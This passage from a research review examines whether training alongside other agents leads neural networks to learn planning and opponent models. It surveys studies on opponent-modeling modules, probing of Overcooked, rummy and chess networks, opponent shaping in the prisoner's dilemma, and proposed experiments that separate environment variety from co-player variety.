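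Later designs differ mainly in what the module has to predict. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti et al., 2026) argues that no single prediction target suits every game. In rock-paper-scissors only the opponent's next move matters, while a chess player must also consider positions several moves ahead. The paper's agent has separate modules to predict the opponent's actions, the opponent's observations, future states of the game and the agent's own future rewards, and it learns how to weight them. The paper reports that this agent matches or beats earlier methods in foraging, predator–prey, poker and football games. In some environments, predicting the agent's own rewards was more useful than predicting the opponent's actions, so the most useful "opponent model" may contain little information about the opponent.

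Petran and Edelkamp (2027), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, tested when an agent benefits from a module that predicts which piece of food its opponent is heading for. Two agents competed for food on an 11-by-11 grid, with fog hiding anything beyond a short distance. Where training succeeded, agents with the module earned 95 to 99.9% of the score that two equal players would each get, compared with 77 to 88% for ordinary agents on the map with scattered food. The advantage disappeared when food was plentiful or when the opponent pursued the learner rather than the food.

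The researchers then blanked out the module's predictions after training. On the map with dense food, the agents kept their advantage, so the module had helped mainly by making training more stable. On the other map, the agents relied on the predictions, but less so as the fog thinned. An agent can therefore benefit from an opponent model during training without using it to choose its moves.

Petran and Edelkamp also had to train the module before they connected it to the rest of the agent. When they trained both parts together from scratch, the module's early predictions were little better than noise, so the main network learned to ignore them and rarely started using them again. This is an example of the reachability problem that Hubinger and colleagues describe.

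Designers can also build in the final step, comparing options. *Strategy-Augmented Planning for Large Language Models via Opponent Exploitation* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) does this for a small real-time strategy game. A language model identifies the opponent's strategy from a summary of its play. A program then goes through every strategy in a space the researchers defined and selects the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. Each strategy specifies choices such as how many workers gather resources and whether to attack or defend. The system as a whole satisfies all four claims in the table, but the researchers wrote the search themselves.

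If a built-in module improves play, that shows that information about the opponent is useful in that game, but it is only weak evidence that a network would learn to extract that information from reward alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning supplies only a reward, whereas in these systems the designers also chose what to predict and connected the predictions to the agent's decisions. Most of them also trained the module on correct answers, which often included information hidden from the agent during play.

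*SkyNet* (2026) compares an ordinary card-playing agent with one that has extra training objectives. These encourage the agent to retain hidden information that matters for the outcome, but don't require it to work out explicitly what the hidden cards are. Probes trained on the ordinary agent's internal state predicted the total value of the opponent's hidden cards no better than guessing the average. In the modified agent, the best probe explained about 17% of the variation in that total. The ordinary agent might still encode the total in a form that these simple probes cannot read.

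### Partner models that arise untaught

In other cases, agents do form a representation of the other agent without any special module. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play the cooking game Overcooked with a partner. Partners differed in how quickly they prepared ingredients and served soup, and the agent could tell its partner which of these jobs to do. The agent had a general-purpose recurrent memory and earned rewards only for cooking and serving soup.

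At the start of a game, probes trained on the agent's memory could not predict how fast its partner was, but they became more accurate as the agent spent time with the partner. When the researchers swapped in a partner with the opposite strengths halfway through, the agent switched the new partner to the other job and soup production recovered. A version that could perceive only its own position and what it was holding also coped with unfamiliar partners. It delivered an average of 9.4 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for an agent trained with a single partner and 1.1 for an agent without memory.

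Probes recovered partners' speeds most accurately from agents that had trained with varied partners and could assign those partners' jobs. They did worse on agents that had trained with one partner, and worst on agents that had trained with varied partners but could not influence them. This suggests that agents encoded their partners' abilities well only when those abilities affected what the agents should do, and that meeting varied partners was not enough. Group size is a poor measure of social complexity for a similar reason.

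However, probes could read some information about speed in agents that had trained with only one partner. Those agents had no need to distinguish between partners, so some of what the probes found may be a by-product of a memory that stores recent events. Mon-Williams and colleagues compared their probes with ones trained on random numbers, but a comparison with probes trained on the agents' raw observations would have been a stricter test. They also did not report testing whether changing the agents' memories changed their decisions. The study is good evidence that agents can learn to encode who their partners are, but the agents could have assigned jobs well with a simple rule, such as giving each partner the job it has been doing faster.

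In *IRumAI*, Mohan (2026) trained an agent that plays Indian rummy without search, then used a probe to predict which 13 cards its opponent was holding. The probe's 13 highest-ranked cards included 47% of the opponent's actual hand. The choice of comparison matters here, because a method that treats every card not known to be elsewhere as equally likely already gets 37%. Mohan concludes that the network implicitly models the hidden hand.

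But when a player takes a card from the open pile, everyone can see it, and it stays in that player's hand until it is discarded. The agent's input lists the cards its opponent has taken this way. The comparison method ignores that list, so the probe could do better just by reading a copy of it from the activations. Comparing the probe with one trained directly on the input would show whether the network had computed anything more.

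So far, few studies seem to have probed for models of other agents that networks learn without being taught to. The rummy and cooking studies both found information about the other player, but neither tested whether the agent uses it to compare its options.

### A chess network that looks past the reply

Stronger evidence of look-ahead comes from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a tree search written by programmers. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without the search, using about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version could not.

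In one puzzle, White moves a knight to the square g6, where Black has to capture it with a pawn. White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though the rook won't move there until after Black's reply. The researchers tested this by replacing the network's activations for one square at a time with activations from a slightly altered board.

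In one of the middle layers, replacing the activations for the square of the player's next move after the reply reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower its probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential other square, excluding the first move's square and the altered square, had an average effect of 0.55, enough to lower the probability from 50% to 37%. The researchers also found a component that often carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting this one connection to zero would lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less.

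Finally, a probe given the square of the first move identified the square of the player's following move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in an untrained copy of the network. These results show that the network represents its own later move and that this representation affects its present choice. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) studied 609 puzzles in which the network gave about equal probability to two good first moves. Disrupting the later move in one line often made the network favour the first move of the other. We would expect this if the network were comparing where the two lines led. Cruz also found traces of moves up to seven turns ahead, counting both players' turns, although the probes were much less accurate at that distance. He acknowledges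 that the results could still come from sophisticated pattern matching.

There is less evidence that the network takes the opponent's replies into account. Cruz's probes could read information about those replies, but disrupting the squares where they landed had no significant direct effect when no other move shared those squares. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies may be obvious in these puzzles, or that disrupting the opponent's best reply does not make the first move look worse. The second explanation seems plausible, because a knight sacrifice looks even better if nobody captures the knight. The network may therefore still consider the replies, but the experiments don't show that it chooses a move by predicting them.

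The network also cannot recognize a particular opponent. Jenner and colleagues adapted it to take only the current board as input, so it processes a position the same way whether the opponent is a beginner or a grandmaster. It can still represent how a strong player would reply, so an agent can look ahead in a two-player game without the kind of partner model that Mon-Williams and colleagues looked for.

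Even when look-ahead works, it does not always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer of the same network favoured the correct move but the final output did not. The usual signs of look-ahead were present, but later layers increasingly favoured safe play over the sacrifices that many of the puzzles required. When the researchers pushed the network's activations away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. The network seems to combine look-ahead with learned habits, as we would expect from the version of the toy model in which each further bit of search is harder to build than the last.

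### Influencing an agent that learns

A chess player has to anticipate the opponent's next move, but an agent that meets another learner repeatedly can also affect what that learner becomes. Jakob Foerster and colleagues built this idea into an algorithm in 2018. An ordinary learner adjusts its weights, θ₁, to increase its expected reward V₁(θ₁, θ₂), and treats the other agent's weights, θ₂, as fixed. Foerster's learner instead increases

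V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), with Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)/∂θ₂.

Δθ₂ is the predicted change to the other agent's weights from its next learning step, and η is the size of that step. Because Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the learner favours behaviour that will lead the other agent to learn things that benefit the learner. Researchers call this opponent shaping. The opponent model is built in, since the designers have to specify how the other agent learns.

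Most of this work uses the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting always gives a player a higher reward in a single round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Ordinary learners usually end up defecting. Alexander Meulemans and colleagues explained how learners that shape one another's learning could avoid this. The best strategy against an ordinary learner is extortion: making cooperation worthwhile for the other player while keeping a larger share of the reward. When two extortionists play each other, each makes the other more cooperative.

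In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents that learned to cooperate with one another without a built-in account of how the other agent learns. The agents played 100-round games. Half of the games were against another learning agent, and half were against a fixed strategy defined by five random probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents weren't told which kind of opponent they had, so they had to infer it from the play.

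The varied pool matters because the best strategy depends on the opponent. An agent does best by defecting every time against a player who always cooperates, but by cooperating until near the end against one who copies its last move. If the agent only ever meets one of these players, training can build the right response into its weights. If it may meet either, it has to identify the player during the game and adjust.

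This ability to adjust makes the agent easier to influence. Weis and colleagues trained an agent against the fixed strategies, froze its weights, and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort the first by exploiting the way it adapted within a game. When the researchers paired two agents that had learned to extort and continued training them, both became more cooperative.

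Two comparisons support this explanation. Agents given information about their opponent's identity at the start ended up defecting against one another, as did agents that trained only against other learners. The second comparison is less clear for one of the two training methods, because the researchers removed both the fixed strategies and that method's pretraining on games between them.

Cooperation appeared with both training methods, but only one of them gives the agents a way to plan. In that method, the agent has a model that predicts how the game will continue, and it uses simulated continuations to estimate the value Q of each action. It then chooses actions with probability

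π(a) ∝ p(a) exp(βQ(a)),

where p(a) is the probability that the model first gave to action a, and β sets how strongly the estimates count. If the model gives cooperation and defection equal probability but βQ is 2 higher for cooperation, the agent cooperates 88% of the time. The designers built in this comparison, so it isn't evidence of learned planning.

The other method is ordinary model-free reinforcement learning, with no built-in simulation. It also led to cooperation, so we cannot tell from the agents' behaviour whether they plan. The word "shaping" may also imply more foresight than the agents need. Training can favour an extortionate strategy because it earns more reward, even if the agent never represents how its opponent will adapt, just as natural selection can favour bluffing in an animal that does not understand it.

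### Memory, statistics or search?

The simplest alternative explanation is that agents memorize a response to each opponent or position. This doesn't fit the cooking agents well, because they adapted to partners who worked at speeds not seen in training. Memorization is also unlikely to explain the chess results, because Cruz found that the same component carries information back from later moves in many different puzzles, and that this depends on the pattern of squares rather than on whether the later move is the third or the fifth.

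It is harder to rule out that the agents rely on statistics of recent moves. The fixed strategies that Weis and colleagues used react only to the previous round, so an agent could identify one by counting how often it cooperates after each outcome. This tally is a simple model of the opponent, but it doesn't represent the opponent's goals or reasoning. The cooking agents could likewise have inferred a partner's speed from how quickly it finished its work.

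Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested this explanation in language models, which had learned from text rather than from playing against other agents. In repeated games with two possible moves, probes could read the opponent's mix of moves from the models' activations. But a predictor trained on the game information in the prompt did nearly as well, so little more than counting is needed to explain this result. The same kind of predictor was close to chance at identifying the opponent's type, while the probes did better. The models had therefore computed something about the opponent's type that simple statistics did not provide.

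A third possibility is that the structure of the game encourages look-ahead, whether or not the player faces another agent. The Sokoban networks learned to plan in a single-player puzzle, and chess shares some of its features, including many possible sequences of moves and early mistakes that a player can't undo. In many of the chess puzzles, the opponent's best reply is a simple recapture, so the opponent behaves much like a predictable part of the environment.

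Leela is also poor evidence for the effect of opponents because of its training. Its developers trained the network to match how often a tree search visited each move, and Jenner and colleagues note that the version they studied learned from searches that used an earlier network. The training data thus contained the results of comparing sequences of moves, and the network may have learned to look ahead because it had to imitate a search in a single pass. That would still be learned look-ahead, but it would not show that playing against an opponent produces it.

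Researchers could separate the opponent's effect from the game's by keeping the rules the same and changing only who replies. They could train one network against a program that always gives the same reply in a given position, which makes the game a solitary puzzle, and an identical network against opponents with different habits. They could then alter the second network's representation of its opponent and check whether it switches to the option that would be best against the opponent now represented.

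Sobotka and colleagues tried a similar intervention on their language models. Pushing the activations towards a particular belief about the game changed the models' actions only weakly. The models often failed to act on useful information they had about their opponents. The researchers calculated that choosing the best action for the decoded beliefs would have improved the models' payoffs in about 95% of games.

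## What happens when experiments vary both the tasks and the other agents?

The clearest evidence of learned planning comes from Sokoban, which has no other agents, while the evidence about opponent models comes from other games. These experiments used different networks and different amounts of training, so they can't show whether the tasks or the other agents are more likely to produce planning. To compare the two, researchers need to vary both in the same experiment.

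### The ideal experiment

A simple design would have six groups of identical networks. Three groups would train in a few environments and three in many. Within each set of three, one group would train without co-players, one with a single co-player whose behaviour never changes, and one with many different co-players. All the networks would get the same amount of training. Researchers would then use probes and interventions to look for plans in the networks, as in the Sokoban studies.

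All six groups are necessary because the two pressures may interact. Suppose 10% of networks learn to plan when they train alone in a few environments, and either many environments or varied co-players would raise this to 30%. If the effects add up, 50% of networks should plan when they get both. If the figure is 90%, each pressure makes the other more effective, and it makes little sense to ask which one matters more.

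This design is hard to carry out. The game has to work with or without a co-player, which rules out Go. It is also unclear whether "the same amount of training" includes training the co-players. A group with a harder mixture of tasks may simply need longer to learn, so researchers should compare the groups at several points in training.

The most closely related studies evaluate agents mostly by their scores. Their least social condition is usually self-play, so they compare training alongside more varied agents with training alongside less varied ones, and provide little evidence about agents that train alone.

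### Levels and co-players, one at a time

In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) studied both factors in four games. They trained agents in self-play on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels. Separately, they trained populations of one to eight agents (up to 16 in Capture the Flag) on a single level.

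Training on more levels improved performance on new levels in all four games, and the performance gap between familiar and new levels almost disappeared with about 1,000 training levels. Larger populations of agents helped in Overcooked and Capture the Flag, but made no significant difference in a game about harvesting apples or one about avoiding collisions.

In Capture the Flag, the researchers rated agents on the Elo scale used in chess. Increasing the number of training levels from one to 10,000 raised the rating on new levels from 258 to 1,369. Increasing the population from one agent to 16 raised the rating from 751 to 1,145, which by the standard formula means winning about 91% of matches against the weaker group. The two gains can't be compared directly because the experiments used different tests. The researchers compared the populations on a level where all of them had trained,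 so the result doesn't show whether varied co-players help agents cope with new levels. The comparison also had no group with both many levels and a large population, so it can't show whether the effect of one depends on the other.

The apple game does show that the two factors are hard to separate, because changing the companions' training environments also changed what they were like to play with. An agent earned the most when it had trained on one level and its five companions had trained on 10,000. It earned the least when it had trained on 10,000 and they had trained on one. One possible reason is that companions with more varied training left more apples unpicked, and apples grow back only if some remain nearby.

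### Many kitchens or many partners?

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of variety more directly. One group of agents learned Overcooked by self-play in a huge number of automatically generated kitchens. Other agents trained in a single kitchen, either with a population of partners or with one partner that sometimes acted at random. Every method got 3 billion training steps. The researchers then paired each agent with unfamiliar partners that had learned by the same method from different starting weights.

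The agents that had trained in many kitchens worked best with strangers, even in five standard kitchens where the other agents had trained and they had not. In 100 new kitchens, the agents that had trained with varied partners in one kitchen scored zero. With human partners, the many-kitchen agents outscored those trained with a population. They scored lower than the agents whose partner had sometimes acted at random, but those agents had the advantage of having trained in the test kitchen.

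Jha and colleagues use a smaller game to explain why training in new kitchens can prepare an agent for new partners. Two agents must reach different green squares. If the squares never move, a pair can settle on a rule such as "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails when one of them meets an agent with the opposite rule. If the squares move every time, no such rule works, and the agents have to take into account where everyone is. Agents trained this way earned 0.93 of the maximum reward with partners they hadn't trained with, close to the 0.955 that a perfect player would get. But when they added a second pair of squares that would also earn the reward, the figure fell to 0.40. Varied layouts seem to prevent rules about particular places, but they help less when partners have to agree on one of several equally good options.

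Jha and colleagues also trained agents in many kitchens with a partner that acted at random half the time. These agents scored 28 in the five standard kitchens, compared with 131 for agents trained in many kitchens without the random partner. The researchers suggest that the combination needed a larger network and more training, so the low score is only weak evidence that the two kinds of variety work against each other. A partner that makes random moves is also a poor substitute for partners with different strategies.

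*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a crossed design. Its foraging game has two goals, and the two agents earn a reward only when both stand on the same one. The table shows how the four training methods performed when conditions changed.

| Training | One partner (a copy of itself) | Many partners |
|---|---|---|
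| One environment | Fails when the goals move | Fails when the goals move |
| Many environments | Copes when the goals move, but does worse with strangers | Copes with moved goals and strangers together |

When both the goals and the partner were new, agents trained in many environments with one partner earned about half as much as those trained with a variety of both environments and partners. This fits the earlier result with the extra squares, since the partners again have to agree on one of two good options. The combined method also did best in Overcooked, including with 73 human participants.

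However, the groups differed in more than their environments and partners. Only the combined group was also trained to predict the next state of the game. Removing this objective clearly lowered performance, so some of the advantage came from it. The combined method also needs a pool of partners, which the researchers had to train first.

Zhang and colleagues found that a probe could tell from an agent's internal state whether its partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and that the probe became more accurate as the game went on. The same test failed on an agent trained in many kitchens with one partner. The combined agents also changed their behaviour to suit the partner. For example, one agent put its onion in the nearest pot when it could rely on a skilled partner to add the next, but with a less skilled partner it used another pot that needed only one more onion.

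This is good evidence that the agents adapted to their partners, but it does not show that they planned. An agent could have learned a separate habit for each level of skill. The researchers also compared the agent's behavior only across different partners. They did not alter its internal estimate of the partner to see whether its choice changed. The training objective may have produced the representation, because predicting the next state requires some prediction of the partner.

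### Worlds and opponents that change together

Other studies vary tasks and co-players together to produce more capable agents. The best known is XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world described by Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*. They define a task as

x = (w, (g₁, …, gₙ), (π₂, …, πₙ)),

where w is the layout of the world, each g is one player's goal, and each π is the policy of one of the other players. Changing an opponent therefore creates a new task by definition, just as moving a wall does.

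The researchers trained five generations of agents. At first the co-players either did nothing or acted at random, and the best agent of each generation then joined them. A program selected tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent in training. As the agents improved, the program chose stronger opponents and more competitive games. The final agent earned some reward in every test task that a human could solve, including games such as hide-and-seek that it had not trained on.

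Performance fell by about 65% without task selection. But this selection changed worlds, goals and opponents together, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. XLand would suit a crossed experiment, because the same world and goal can be combined with an inactive, a random or a skilled co-player.

Some of the agent's behaviour looks like planning. In one task, it could earn a reward by putting a black pyramid on an orange floor or by bringing the pyramid close to a yellow sphere. It set off for the floor, then saw the sphere and switched to the second option. But the designers had built in a module that estimates the value of each option and favours the best, so the agent's comparison of the two options is not evidence of learned optimization.

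*MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023) shows why the effects of environments and opponents are hard to average. It measures regret, the difference between an agent's score and the best possible score. In an invented example, pairing the environment and the opponent that each have the highest average regret gives a regret of 0.4, while another pairing gives 0.6. The paper reports the same pattern in agents trained on a laser-tag game and a racing game. For instance, an opponent that attacks head-on may be most dangerous in an open space, while a defensive one is harder to beat in winding corridors.

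Their training method looks for the most difficult pairings. In laser tag, it first chose larger mazes, then moved to smaller ones after better opponents had joined, because the smaller mazes brought the players together sooner. Agents trained this way beat specialists that had trained only on the test levels. The researchers compared their method with six simpler ones, which combined two ways of choosing environments with three ways of choosing opponents. All six used many environments and other agents, so they are better for comparing training methods than for comparing the two pressures.

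### Language models and evolved agents

Studies of language models have the same difficulty. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) compares training against random players, tree-search programs and copies of the model. Before training, the model won about 57% of games against the random player and as few as 5% against the strongest search program. In uneven games, the stronger side kept winning with the same strategies, so the model saw a narrower range of actions. Self-play produced the most balanced games and the largest improvement in win rate. This improvement could have come from the opponent's ability to adapt, its closer match in strength or the greater variety of play.

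The two pressures are even harder to separate when one model writes questions for another to answer, as in the method that *R-Diverse* tries to improve. The first model affects the second only through the questions it writes, so removing the first model would also remove the second model's tasks.

*Embodied Dyadic Interaction Increases Complexity of Neural Dynamics* uses simulated evolution instead of gradient descent. The researchers evolved simple agents, in pairs or alone, and selected them for the entropy (a measure of variety) of their neural activity. Across 100 runs, the agents evolved in pairs had the most complex activity while they were interacting. When tested alone, the same agents had less complex activity than agents evolved alone.

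Entropy does not measure planning, since random activity can have high entropy. The experiment also varied only the agents' company, not their tasks. But it shows why researchers should test socially trained agents alone as well as together. Otherwise they could mistake the effect of a partner's presence for a lasting change in the network. *Shrunken Social Brains?* (Reséndiz-Benhumea, Sangati and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar model to study why brains became smaller in some social insects and in Neolithic humans. It draws on the idea that cognition can extend beyond the brain, so an animal may rely on its surroundings for part of its thinking.

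### Separating company from variety

The main confound in all these studies is that adding co-players also adds variety, because each environment can now require several different replies. If agents trained with company plan more, the reason could be that other agents react and learn, or simply that the task has become more diverse. Researchers could separate these explanations by replacing the co-players with simpler versions:

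| Co-player | Behaviour varies | Responds to the learner's moves | Learns during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
| Recordings of many agents | Yes | No | No |
| Many scripted or frozen agents | Yes | Yes | No |
| Learning agents | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each row adds one property to the row above, so comparing neighbouring rows shows what that property contributes. Recordings are the least realistic. In Overcooked, a recorded partner might reach for a dish that the learner has already taken, then carry on as if holding the dish. Scripted agents avoid this problem because they can respond to the state of the game.

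A learning opponent also tends to become stronger over time, which could help the learner even if the opponent never adapted to its particular weaknesses. To control for this, researchers could save copies of an opponent while it trains with one network, then train a second network against those copies in the same order. The copies would not be adapting to the second network.

These comparisons work only if the co-players in each group are equally varied, and counting them is not enough to establish this. When *PopGen* compared pools of different sizes with the same training budget, the average reward with unfamiliar partners improved little once a pool had more than four partners. McKee and colleagues estimate how often two agents would choose different actions in the same situation. This measures variety better than a count does, but different actions can lead to the same result.

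For Kuhn poker, Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues divided one player's possible strategies into six regions, according to which counter-strategy beats them, and chose one scripted training opponent from each. These opponents require different replies, which is the kind of variety that matters in the toy model.

The confound also works in the other direction, because partners behave differently in different environments. Zhang and colleagues measured how varied the behavior in their partner pools was, on a scale where 0 means all partners behave identically. Across the five standard kitchens, partners trained in many kitchens were about as varied as partners trained in one (0.30 and 0.31). But in one kitchen the scores were 0.25 and 0.38, and in another they were 0.39 and 0.24. Using the same frozen partners for every group would remove differences in how the partners had trained. Researchers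 would still have to measure partner variety in each environment, because a partner may act differently in a narrow corridor than in an open room.

With these controls, we would learn much more from testing the networks for planning than from comparing their scores again. If networks trained with varied recordings planned as often as networks trained with learning agents, variety would be enough to explain the effect of training with others. If planning became more common only when the other agents responded to the learner, that would support Humphrey's account of why social life is demanding.
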